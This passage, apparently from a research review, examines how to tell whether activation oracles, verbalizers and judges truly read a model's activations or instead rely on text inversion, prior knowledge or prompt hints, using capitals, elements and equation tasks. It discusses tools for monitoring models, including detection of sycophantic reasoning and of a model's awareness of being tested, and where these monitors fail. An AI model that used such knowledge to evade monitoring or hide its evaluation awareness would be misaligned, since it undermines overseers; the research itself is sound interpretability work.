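The difference of differences rules out guesses unrelated to the list, but it doesn't show whether the judge found the city in the list or inferred it from other words there. For example, the list might contain "Haryana" but not its capital, "Chandigarh". Under the neutral prompt, the judge answers "Haryana", which is marked wrong. Under the city prompt, it infers the capital from "Haryana" and answers "Chandigarh", which is marked right. With a shuffled list, the same inference gives the capital of some other place, which is marked wrong. The whole gain from the judge's knowledge of geography would therefore appear in the last column of the table as if the judge had read the list better.

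With ten dots, the right capital matched one of the top ten word tokens in 78.4% of DeepSeek V3's lists and 73.5% of Kimi K2's. Under the city prompt, Sonnet's first guess was right 87.6% and 84.3% of the time, respectively. So in at least 9.2% of DeepSeek V3's examples and 10.8% of Kimi K2's, Sonnet named a capital that direct match didn't find in the top ten. Sonnet may have found the name further down the list of fifty, assembled it from fragments too short for direct match to count, or known the capital of a place named in the list.

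Repeating the city prompt with the capitals' names deleted from the lists would help to settle this. Brauer and colleagues ran this kind of test only on two-fact addition, where they replaced the correct numbers in the lists with random ones and the judge's accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that the judge selects answers from the list rather than generating them, but this may not carry over to capitals. Knowing that Chandigarh is the capital of Haryana is no harder for a language model than knowing that boron is element 5, but the city prompt specifies exactly which fact to supply, while the addition prompt never mentions elements.

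Another test would be to give the judge a false hint. Brauer and colleagues conclude that an auditor can get better results from the pipeline with a hypothesis about what to look for, but they tried only correct hypotheses. An auditor may wrongly suspect that a model is representing a city, and it matters whether the judge then names a city anyway. One could use the city prompt on lists from element questions, and the element prompt on lists from capital questions. The prompts allow the judge to decline, so a careful judge should either decline or report that the evidence points to something else.

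Research on judges of ordinary text has a good design for this. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached a false label to each of two answers and asked six language models to choose the better one. In one version, the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950. In the other, they swapped the dates and changed nothing else. A judge that looks only at the answers should make the same choice both times. On creative writing, all six judges chose the first answer more often when it had the later date, with increases ranging from 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. These are older models, and a fake date is a cruder cue than the word "city", so the effect sizes may not transfer. The design still applies, because swapping the labels reverses the hint while holding the evidence fixed.

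Marioriyad and colleagues also checked whether the judges mentioned the dates when they explained their choices. On creative writing, four of the six never did, and the other two did so in 1% and 5% of cases. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates 57% of the time and still shifted by 32 points. These results suggest that a judge can follow a hint without mentioning it. Brauer and colleagues ask their judge to think briefly before it answers, but those thoughts may not show whether it used the list, its own knowledge or a hint in the prompt. Changing the hint is a safer test than reading the judge's thoughts.

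### Prompts without usable evidence

The simplest way to measure what the judge can guess from a prompt alone is to send the prompt with an empty list. Running this blind baseline with both prompts would complete the comparison. The neutral prompt would provide a measure of how well the judge guesses from its general instructions, and any improvement with the city or element prompt would show how much naming the type helps.

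Giving the judge an empty list would add little on the capitals task, where even the best constant guess is almost always wrong. It would be more informative on the element task, where the judge gets ten guesses. That test has three questions per element, so a judge that always named the same ten elements could be right on at most 30 of the 236 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, or 12.7%. The shuffled score under the element prompt was only 2.5%, at least partly because a judge given a wrong list still bases its guesses on it. Without a list, the judge could name whichever ten elements seemed most likely, and its score might be several times higher. This would hardly change the conclusion for Sonnet, which scored 98.7% on the real lists, but it could completely change the conclusion on a task with fewer possible answers.

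However, a language model may treat an empty input as a special case. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical texts and asked which was better, with a tie as an allowed answer. Since there is no difference to find, any preference is an invention. Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts. When both texts were empty or contained only spaces, it picked a winner in all 80 trials. Pooling the results would give a false preference rate of 67%, which describes neither situation. (The 80 trials repeat just two prompts, so they are really two observations.)

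If the evidence list is empty, the judge might decline every time because something is obviously missing, which would make the prompt look less helpful than it is. It might also produce answers that it would never give with a list present. A better control would use a list that looks normal, which could contain fifty punctuation marks and format words or come from a run in which the subject model received filler without a question. It would also help to run one version that lets the judge decline, to measure whether it invents things, and another that requires an answer, to measure how well it can guess.

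The tests with identical texts also show why a judge's prompt can't be evaluated on blank evidence alone. Usami and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with a strict one, which told the judge to choose a winner only if it had a material advantage. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged 102 pairs of identical texts under each prompt, and neither ever chose a winner. But on pairs with a real difference, the strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 82.4% to 58.8%, and Qwen3.6-35B's from 87.3% to 79.4%.

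For Qwen2.5-32B, most of the lost answers became ties. Out of 204 verdicts, ties rose from 1 to 67, correct choices fell from 168 to 120 and wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. When the judge did choose, its accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The strict prompt therefore made this judge more cautious and its choices somewhat more reliable, but the judge also missed many more differences. A prompt that discouraged an activation judge from guessing could easily have the same effect. It would lower the score on blank lists, as intended, but also on real lists where the evidence was weak but genuine. The two scores need to appear together, and declined answers need to be counted separately from wrong cities to distinguish caution from error.

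### Yes/no questions and constant bias

Prompt framing has its strongest effect on yes/no questions, where it can push a judge towards the same answer on every example. Activation oracles, for instance, lean towards "No", which explains how the original oracle could have chance accuracy on sycophancy and still have an AUC of 0.83. An earlier evaluation found oracles to be near chance on similar tasks, and Bauer and colleagues attribute that result largely to this lean rather than to a lack of information.

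To calculate the AUC, they use the difference between the oracle's scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No" before it picks one. Call this difference *s*. The oracle answers yes when *s* is above zero. With s⁺ for a random yes example, s⁻ for a random no example, and ties counted as half,

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Suppose that *s* = *b* + *m*, where *b* is a constant lean and *m* varies with the example. The comparison *b* + m⁺ > *b* + m⁻ holds exactly when m⁺ > m⁻, so *b* cancels. For example, suppose *m* is 3 and 1 for two examples whose answer is yes, and 0 and −2 for two whose answer is no. If *b* is −5, the values of *s* are −2, −4, −5 and −7. All are negative, so the oracle always answers no and its accuracy is 50%. But both yes examples score higher than both no examples, so the AUC is 1.

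If a new phrasing makes the oracle equally more inclined to say yes on every example, its accuracy may change a lot, but its AUC won't change. Bauer and colleagues found that AUC was much less sensitive to phrasing than accuracy was, which suggests that many rewordings mostly shift the threshold.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, write out the separate effects for judges that choose between two texts. For item *i*, judge *j* and wording or answer order *c*, their model is

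log-odds of choosing the first text = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε

Here q_i is the preference that the judges share on item i, and a_j is how strongly judge j responds to it. Judge j's constant lean is b_j, the effect of condition c on all judges is δ_c, and its extra effect on judge j is κ_jc. The remainder is ε. For a single judge under a single condition, b_j, δ_c and κ_jc are the same for every item, so the AUC depends only on a_j q_i and ε.

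What it keeps isn't necessarily evidence from the activations. Ba and colleagues point out that q_i is only what the judges agree on, and they may agree for bad reasons. In particular, it may include a prior that varies from item to item. Suppose half the examples in a sycophancy test are about personal disputes and half are about science, and that 80% of the replies on disputes are sycophantic, compared with 20% of those on science. An oracle that detects only the topic, and says yes more readily to disputes, gives a higher score to the yes example in 64% of random pairs and the same score in 32%. Its AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. That is close to the real oracle's 0.83, though this oracle knows nothing about whether any particular reply is sycophantic. (The percentages are invented, and there is no suggestion that the actual test has this flaw.)

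Mixing different kinds of questions can cause the same problem. An oracle may lean towards yes on questions about sentiment and towards no on questions about language, so its bias varies across the test. If yes is also correct more often for the sentiment questions, pooling the two kinds raises the AUC even if the activations contribute nothing.

One remedy is to compare only examples that match on the confounding variable. Ba and colleagues do this for a different purpose, trying to predict which verdicts of a panel of judges are wrong. They group items on which exactly the same judges voted for the same side, calculate an AUC within each group, and average the AUCs, weighting each by the group's number of comparable pairs. Any measure based only on the votes then falls to 0.5, because the votes are identical within a group. Grouping the sycophancy examples by topic would likewise reduce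 the AUC of the oracle that uses only the topic to 0.5. This method works only for priors that the researchers have thought of, and small groups make the result noisy.

Bauer and colleagues' benchmark also tests whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully when it is given activations from the same tokens in different contexts. A prior that depends only on the question or on those tokens can't produce different answers. But the answers may differ because the oracle is recovering the earlier context through text inversion.

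There is weak evidence that rewording the judge's prompt can also help identify individual verdicts that deserve less trust. For two of their benchmarks, Ba and colleagues had five models judge each pair in both orders and under three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one that made any material error disqualifying, and one that told the judge to check the facts first. They treated a change in verdict across these conditions as a warning sign and combined it with two measures of uncertainty into a risk score. The score's AUC for detecting wrong verdicts was 0.654 and 0.632, against 0.640 and 0.603 for the best simpler measure. These margins are smaller than the variation between repeated trials.

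Their model would also need changing before anyone applied it to lists of decoded tokens. It assumes that, for a given judge, a wording shifts every item's log-odds by the same amount. In Brauer and colleagues' results, naming the answer type raised Sonnet's accuracy on Kimi K2 by 22 points for capitals but left it unchanged for elements. The model has no term for a wording effect that varies by item, so it would treat most of that difference as noise.

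## Baselines that withhold the activations

Another way to find out how much the activations contribute is to take them away and ask the same questions. The result depends on what the answering model gets in their place.

| Baseline | The answering model sees | If the verbalizer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The question alone | The activations contributed something, though perhaps only the input text |
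| Text-only | The question and the subject model's input text | The activations contributed something this model couldn't work out from the text |
| Inversion | The question and a text reconstructed from the activations | The verbalizer used something missing from the reconstruction |

Suppose the subject model reads a sentence about Marie Curie, and a verbalizer has to name the country where the person in the sentence was born. A blind model would have to guess, probably naming a populous country. A text-only model sees the name and answers "Poland". An inversion model also answers "Poland" if its reconstruction contains "Marie Curie", but it will answer "France" if the reconstruction instead names her daughter, Irène Curie.

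The activations come from the text and the reconstruction comes from the activations, so neither step adds information about the input. If the same model answers in all three cases, the inversion score should usually fall between the other two. That makes the inversion baseline easier to beat than the text-only one, and a bad reconstruction makes it easier still. However, the inversion baseline can match the information available to the verbalizer. The activations of a single token may be missing most of a long document, so a baseline that reads the whole document is a poor guide to how a verbalizer given only those activations found its answers.

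The reconstructing model shouldn't be given the question, or it could write the answer into the text. The inverter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) converts the last token's activation into a few artificial input tokens, and a language model writes a text from them without being given the question.

A tie between the verbalizer and the text-only baseline shows that the text was enough to pass the test. The verbalizer may still have used the activations, and the subject model may still have computed the answer itself.

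### Recalling facts from text and from activations

Li and colleagues ran text-only and inversion baselines on tests that earlier researchers had used to validate verbalizers. They studied two methods:

- Patchscopes takes the residual of one token at one layer and inserts it into the verbalizer's own computation while the verbalizer processes a separate prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then completes the sentence. If it is a copy of the subject model, it needs no training.
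- Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) takes the residuals of every input token at one layer and feeds them into the verbalizer's first layer. It requires training on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations.

The tests cover six categories of fact, such as the currency of a country or the company behind a product. An answer counts as right if the correct word appears in the first 20 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B as both subject model and verbalizer, the average accuracy over the six categories was 0.64 for LIT and 0.38 for Patchscopes. The same Llama model also scored 0.64 when given the input text and the question but no activations. With Ministral 8B in both roles, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 without activations.

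Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could explain the verbalizers' scores. They trained inversion models on 8.8 million text passages to reproduce each passage from its activations at layer 15, and had a Llama model answer the questions from the reconstructions. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were almost perfect, scoring 95.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. With a single token's activation, the best inversion model for Llama scored only 13.3. It usually kept a sentence's structure but lost the specifics, turning a move to "Pizza Hut Park" into a move to "the Emirates Stadium".

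| Category | Examples | LIT | Text-only | Rebuilt from all tokens | Patchscopes | Rebuilt from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
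| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Text rebuilt from all tokens scores within a point of the original text in every category, so LIT could have reached most of its scores by text inversion. The two categories on athletes are exceptions, because LIT beats both text baselines there by seven or eight points. These differences are statistically significant but hard to see in the average, which gives 36 questions about food the same weight as 1,344 about playing positions. When every example is weighted equally, LIT scores 71% and the text-only baseline 66%.

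LIT's lead may be evidence of something beyond the text, but the results are mixed. The lead could also come from brevity, since LIT has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary Llama model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer. But Li and colleagues also trained an answering model on LatentQA with text in place of the activations, which should have taught it the same brevity, and it did worse on athletes (0.52 and 0.39 from the reconstructions), so brevity isn't a very satisfying explanation. On the other hand, the lead hardly carries over to Ministral, where LIT is two points ahead on positions and five points behind on sports.

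Inversion from one token falls well short of Patchscopes on athletes and constellations, although it does better on currencies and companies. The comparison favours Patchscopes, because Li and colleagues inserted each activation into all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn and accepted a right answer from any layer. When they allowed only one insertion, from layer 15 into the start of the verbalizer, Patchscopes averaged less than 0.10. The reconstructed text then did better on every category except constellations, where both were near 0.05. Patchscopes is also unstable, since running the same combinations one after another instead of in parallel raised its average from 0.38 to 0.49.

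A reconstruction that has lost an athlete's name still leads to the right sport 49% of the time. Some of these correct answers may come from hints in the rest of the sentence, and some may be guesses, since there are only a few popular professional sports. A blind baseline would help separate the two, but these comparisons don't include one.

It is also doubtful that any verbalizer could have clearly beaten the text-only model on these tests. That model is a copy of the subject model, and it reads the input text before the question. Each position in such a model depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the baseline computes essentially the same activations that LIT and Patchscopes are given. The copy also stores the same facts as the subject model, such as a country's currency, so the verbalizer lacks the privileged information that Li and colleagues expected to raise its score. One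 would therefore expect a tie whether the verbalizer reads recalled facts or only the input, which supports their main conclusion that these tests are unsuitable. Distinguishing the two requires a subject model that contains information the verbalizer lacks, which is the idea behind their PersonaQA test.

Even when the activations contain the text, a verbalizer may not be able to use it. Li and colleagues trained Ministral with LIT to read Llama's activations, and its accuracy on currencies was 0.00, although Ministral scores 0.85 from the text. They caution that better training might fix this.

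### Activation oracles and the text around them

Text inversion is a particular concern with activation oracles because of their training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the standard oracle as a copy of the subject model with a small set of added trained weights. Bauer and colleagues report that it is trained on the LatentQA questions, yes/no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle is given activations from a stretch of web text and must produce the tokens before or after it. This last task accounts for about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples. It directly rewards the oracle for recovering nearby text, and a model that can recover text and reason about it can answer many questions without any deeper reading of the activations.

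Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the public oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks where this shortcut shouldn't work. The oracles were at or near chance on all of them:

- Predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject model writes it. The oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem. "10" and "12" came up every time, including when the answer was −8369.
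- Recognising sycophantic reasoning. The subject model had switched its answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning with no such pressure.
- Noticing that a puzzle lacks a necessary fact. The researchers took neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from the subject model's reasoning on complete and incomplete versions of a problem. The words were identical, and only the earlier context differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on both.

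The phrase test is well designed because the tokens under study contain nothing to invert. An oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier context, so a pass would be ambiguous, but this oracle failed. A failure is also ambiguous, because the activations may not contain the information. Bauer and colleagues point out that the subject model doesn't detect that anything is missing in the type of question the puzzles come from. A model that has to do arithmetic without written reasoning may not have computed an answer for the oracle to find.

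Bauer and colleagues dispute the sycophancy result, attributing it to the oracle's bias towards answering "No". But a constant bias can't lower AUC, and the earlier test's AUC was only 0.60 on the subject model's full reply, while Bauer and colleagues reported 0.83. The earlier test used only twenty prompts, so chance may explain part of the gap.

The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack, or abandon its current approach. About 10% of the replies were both correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300. To explain these successes, the researchers rewrote earlier reasoning steps so that the subject model backtracked for a different reason at exactly the same words. In one problem, the model originally checked a multiplication with an algebraic identity, and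 in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle correctly switched to the units digit, but the phrase "units digit" appeared right before the words under study. Every other correct update also repeated a nearby keyword. There were only 15 edited cases, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Blind and text-only baselines undercut another apparent success even more. Chinese models such as Qwen3 often refuse to discuss politically sensitive events that they know about, and the oracle readily described what the subject model was withholding. Jakkli and colleagues concluded that this knowledge came mostly from the oracle's own weights, which it inherits from Qwen3. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well on most prompts. Training had apparently loosened the oracle's censorship, and on some topics it revealed more without activations than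 with them.

Some results held up better. The oracles detected artificial changes to the subject model's activations before the changes became visible in its output, and they beat a text baseline at predicting neighbouring tokens, a task close to their training. When choosing among four possible reasons for backtracking, they got 66% right, against 25% for random guessing. Most of that margin doesn't require activations. A language model that saw only the options and the words under study, such as ". Wait", got 47%, which is three fewer correct answers out of 15.

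A list of options is a strong form of prompt framing and can greatly affect accuracy. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that had to name a secret word. All four were more accurate when the researchers scored a list of candidate words than when the oracle wrote its answer freely. The baseline must therefore get the same list, as it did in the backtracking test. Otherwise, accuracy that comes from the list would be attributed to the activations.

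### Questions about what the model has not yet written

Bauer and colleagues responded to these problems by changing both the training and the tests. They considered LatentQA a poor source of questions because its questions concern details of the prompt, which rewards text inversion, and sometimes things the activations may not contain, which rewards guessing. They replaced it with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads a complete reasoning trace by the subject model, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer from the activations of the first part. They instructed Sonnet to choose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

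With everything else held constant, the new questions raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any of the changes. But it is unclear how well these questions exclude text inversion. The subject model wrote the second part after reading the first, so a copy of it given the first part would often write a similar continuation and could answer the question from that. Sonnet's opinion that a question is hard to answer from the text does not measure how well such a copy would do.

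The score comes from AObench, the group's collection of tests for oracles. In one test, the oracle predicts which answer the subject model would give to a multiple-choice question if its reasoning were cut short and it had to answer. In others, the oracle has to predict backtracking, identify the subject of a problem or find numbers in an equation. AObench also tests for vagueness, which matters here because generic replies are often hard to mark wrong. In the earlier evaluation, about half of 77 replies were vague or generic. For example, an oracle that says the subject model is "unsure about a calculation" may be right about almost any arithmetic problem, even without the activations.

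AObench scores are relative to chance, which corrects for the simplest kind of guessing but not for how well a reader could do from the text alone. Bauer and colleagues chose tasks they hoped would resist text inversion. For open-ended questions about backtracking, they also compared the oracle with a text-only baseline, using a grader to score explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to change course. Given only the last token's activation, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text.

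This is one of the few results in which an activation oracle beats a baseline that reads all the text the subject model had read, but the margin is small. With activations from 20 tokens, the oracle scored 1.94 and roughly matched the baseline, so the extra 30 tokens put it ahead by perhaps a sixth of a point. Unlike the baseline, the oracle had been trained to answer questions about a model's internal state. Its improvement from one token to fifty could come from reading the subject model's reasoning or from recovering text, because fifty activations contain more of both.

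A fairer baseline would be a model with the same training that receives the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and found similar performance, but they don't trust the result enough to present it as strong evidence. They note that this baseline could in effect compute the subject model's activations from the text. If it matched the oracle on every task, they would no longer consider oracles more useful than reading the text for monitoring a model, though oracles could still be useful for interpretability.

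### Reading the difference between two models

Researchers can also choose an input text unrelated to the answer. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a GPT-5 agent had to identify a model's extra training from differences in activations. The study averaged these differences at each of the first five tokens across 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even recovering the input text perfectly from the activations would yield only the openings of random web pages, so it can't explain a correct answer about, say, risky financial advice.

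Guessing could still explain the main agent's results, as could ordinary questioning of the models. The study therefore tested other agents that received no activation differences but could send up to 50 prompts to both models, ten times the main agent's limit. A grader scored the agents on a five-point scale. For most of the 33 retrained models, a score of 2 required identifying the general topic or something close to it. A 4 or 5 required specific details.

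| Agent | Prompts allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The abstract's claim that the main agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details is based on these figures. The second ratio is unreliable because it depends on very few successes. One per cent of 33 models is a third of a model, so the figure presumably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model. That would mean one or two successes out of 165. One more or fewer would change the ratio greatly, so the difference of 29 percentage points is a better summary.

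Broad goals are easier than details to identify without activations. The prompting agents identified them 39% of the time, partly because models trained to play a word-guessing game openly reveal the game in conversation. The rubric was also lenient in places. For models trained on harmful advice, naming either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad was enough for a score of 2. But all the agents benefited from this leniency, so it can't explain the 52-point gap between the main agent, at 91%, and the prompting agents. If 39% is treated as the chance level, the main agent's adjusted score is (0.91 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.85, on broad goals and 0.29 on details. The activations therefore contributed a great deal even on broad goals, the easier measure.

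Another experiment in the study, designed to find out how to remove the traces, also serves as a further control. The researchers mixed unrelated text into the extra training. When half the training text was unrelated, none of the agents averaged above 2 in any setting, although their instructions and the rubric hadn't changed. If an agent could reach a 2 by naming a likely topic, it should still have done so after the traces faded. The experiment also limits how far the result applies to real systems, since ordinary training uses a broad mixture of text and leaves much weaker traces.

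### Descriptions without a question

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders have an advantage over activation oracles because the verbalizer receives no question. If someone asks an oracle whether the subject model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the verbalizer mentioned Russian long before the reply began, without being asked about it. Across five such cases, each involving a different language, mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, whereas a verbalizer naming languages at random would have mentioned those too.

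A verbalizer can still be biased towards particular words, whatever activations it receives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to differences between an original and a retrained model, where each retrained model has a target word that the description should mention. The control measures how often each word appears in descriptions of models with other target words. Most words rarely did, but for one subject model "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions, and "song" was also common. This explains why the method had seemed to work much better on these two words than on many others. The scoring raised the rates further by counting a word as present if it appeared in any of four samples. If the samples were independent, a word with a 12% chance of appearing in each would appear in at least one of the four 40% of the time.

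Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions made things up. They ran the verbalizer on ordinary text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims its descriptions made about that text, and compared each claim with what the text contained. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training, but they were usually related to the text's subject. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens compared with those that appeared once.

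Another check used the partner model that rebuilds activations from descriptions. Only claims that reflect the activation should help with the rebuilding. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the rebuilding more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual inventions. All of these checks cover claims about the input text, which anyone can verify. Claims about what the subject model believes are more interesting and could be less reliable.

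Full text inversion is impossible by design, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the inputs are longer. Partial inversion does happen, and some descriptions quote the input word for word. The researchers concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks they use to measure training progress. They use those tasks to compare verbalizers, and don't claim that a high score requires the activations.

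Their main test of claims about beliefs concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can directly check what Opus 4.6 suspects, so they changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion and observed whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any token's description mentioned a test. A rule like this can produce many false alarms. If each description had a 1% chance of mentioning a test for no reason, 39% of responses would count as aware. They therefore needed a control on real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

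The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried, although several of the changes were within the noise. Both comparisons rule out a verbalizer that mentions tests regardless of its input, but they don't rule out text inversion, because the wording of an evaluation prompt often reveals that it is one. A verbalizer that recovered the phrase "choose one of the following four options" could infer that this was an exam, even if Opus 4.6 never had.

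The effect of the remaining manipulation is harder to attribute to confounds. The researchers added a vector associated with being tested to the subject model's activations without changing the prompt. Mentions of testing rose on all six evaluations they tried, and fell on all six when they subtracted the vector. The vector may also have changed what the subject model wrote, so text recovered from the activations could account for some of the effect. One could measure how much by giving a reader only the steered and unsteered responses and asking which ones seemed to show awareness of a test.

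The autoencoder's verbalizer could also draw answers from its own weights, because it starts as a copy of the model under study. In one audit, the subject model had learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The verbalizer sometimes mentioned the study by name. Its own additional training never included the documents, but it could have inherited knowledge of them from the subject model. However, the choice of layer affected its answers more than we would expect if it were only repeating that knowledge. Verbalizers trained on a layer just before the middle of the subject model mentioned reward models, while those trained on a later layer didn't, although they often mentioned the particular biases that the documents describe.

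### When information about the input is a finding

One objection is that a verbalizer can be informative without outperforming a reader of the text. If an activation contains a fact from the input, then the subject model has kept that fact at that layer and position, which one can't learn from the text alone. Bauer and colleagues say that even if their text-only twin matched the oracle everywhere, they would still want to know whether a specific activation contains a specific piece of information. Li and colleagues accept a version of this objection, since their tests can reveal when a model has discarded part of its input.

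Such a finding is more interesting when the information could easily have been lost. An inverter given the activations of every token at layer 15 recovers the input almost word for word, so we learn very little when a verbalizer reports the name of a country that appeared in the input. A single activation keeps much less. If the activation at the end of a long conversation contains the idea that the user is Russian, the model has kept that idea and dropped most of the rest. A text-only reader might also infer from the conversation that the user is Russian, but that wouldn't show that the model had inferred it.

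Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a similar reason for not simply asking the subject model afterwards whether it was being tested. With the whole transcript available, the model might put together clues it had overlooked while writing, or it might not answer honestly. They speculate that a verbalizer given one activation has less opportunity to draw new conclusions. The exam question example shows the limits of this argument, because a single recovered phrase can be enough to draw a conclusion from.

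The objection therefore succeeds for claims about what an activation contains. These claims need a blind baseline to rule out guesses, and some assurance that the verbalizer hasn't added an inference. The objection doesn't help with claims that a model has worked something out, or believes something its input merely suggests. To support those claims, either the verbalizer has to do better than a reader with the same text and knowledge, or researchers have to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

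## Tasks on which outside knowledge cannot supply the answer

Judges and verbalizers often have the same factual knowledge as the subject model. Researchers can prevent that knowledge from supplying the answer by choosing hidden values that the judge or verbalizer has not learned and cannot infer. If it still gives the right value more often than chance, the value must have come from the activations.

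One way to keep the judge from relying on outside knowledge is to have the subject model calculate a number from arbitrary numbers in its prompt, and to hide that prompt from the judge. Another is to train the subject model on invented facts that the judge has never seen.

### Equations over nonsense variables

The systems of equations in the filler-token study take the first approach. Each problem gives literal values below 100 to a few variables with nonsense names. It defines others by multiplying an earlier variable by 2 or 3 and then adding or subtracting a constant of up to 50. In the example that Brauer and colleagues print, bec is 50, the question concerns cad, and the correct answer is 129. The calculation runs through five values:

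1. bec = 50, which the prompt gives
2. 2 × 50 = 100
3. cad = 100 − 21 = 79
4. 2 × 79 = 158
5. 158 − 29 = 129

The hidden value is 79. The prompt also gives aba = 93, which doesn't affect the answer. Distractors like this one force the subject model to track which number belongs to which name.

General knowledge doesn't connect "cad" with 79, and guessing would rarely succeed. If all starting values and constants are equally likely, no single hidden value appears in more than about 0.5% of problems, so the best five guesses would succeed at most about 2.5% of the time. Keeping only the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved could raise that limit to about 8%, since it solves at least 31% of the full set.

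For 1,824 solved problems, the table shows how often each step is among the first two or first five numbers in the evidence list, and how often it is among Sonnet's first five guesses.

| Step | In the example | Direct, top 2 | Direct, top 5 | Sonnet, top 5 | Sonnet, top 5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given value | 50 | 2% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| First product | 100 | 11% | 41.8% | 42.3% | 2.0% |
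| Hidden value | 79 | 82% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Second product | 158 | 61% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Answer | 129 | 22% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 0.8% |

With two guesses at the hidden value, direct match scores 82.1% and both judges score 82.6%. When the list comes from a different problem, even five guesses succeed less than 2% of the time.

The order of the rows also suggests that the lists don't mostly reflect the input text. The 50 is in the prompt, while the subject model has to compute the 79, yet the 50 is the hardest number to find. In the 812 examples where the hidden value isn't the top number, the top number is the second product 67% of the time, the answer 14% of the time, and unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time. These results are much better evidence against text inversion than those from the element and city tasks.

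To check whether the subject model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues repeated their copying experiment on 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic in the question but different hidden values. Copying the internal state at the filler positions from the donor problem raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. The subject model switched to the donor's answer in only 6.4% of pairs, though its answer changed in some way in 34.7%. Most of the changes were therefore disruptions rather than switches to the donor's answer, but disruption alone wouldn't raise that answer by over two hundred places.

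### What the equations imply about elements and cities

Sonnet gained half a point, but the top-2 score had room to rise by more than twelve. The hidden value is among the first five numbers in 94.8% of lists, so a better way of choosing among those five could put it in the top two more often.

On one-fact addition, Sonnet as judge closes 63% of the gap between the direct-match score and a perfect score (9.5 of 15.2 points). It closes between 61% and 78% on the two-fact and letter-position tasks, depending on the task and subject model, but only 3% on the equations. One-fact addition is the fairest comparison for the equations, because both have a single numerical hidden value and similar direct-match scores. Sonnet is evidently no better than a mechanical check at picking the right number from a list of numbers, and its gains on the other tasks depend on words related to the answer.

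Part of the contrast may come from the judge's instructions. On the equations, several steps of the same calculation appear near the top of the list, and unless the prompt explains how the problems work, Sonnet has no basis for picking the third of the five steps, which is the one the researchers want. A judge given this structure might look for a number whose double or triple is also in the list. The absence of any gain may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the judge's abilities.

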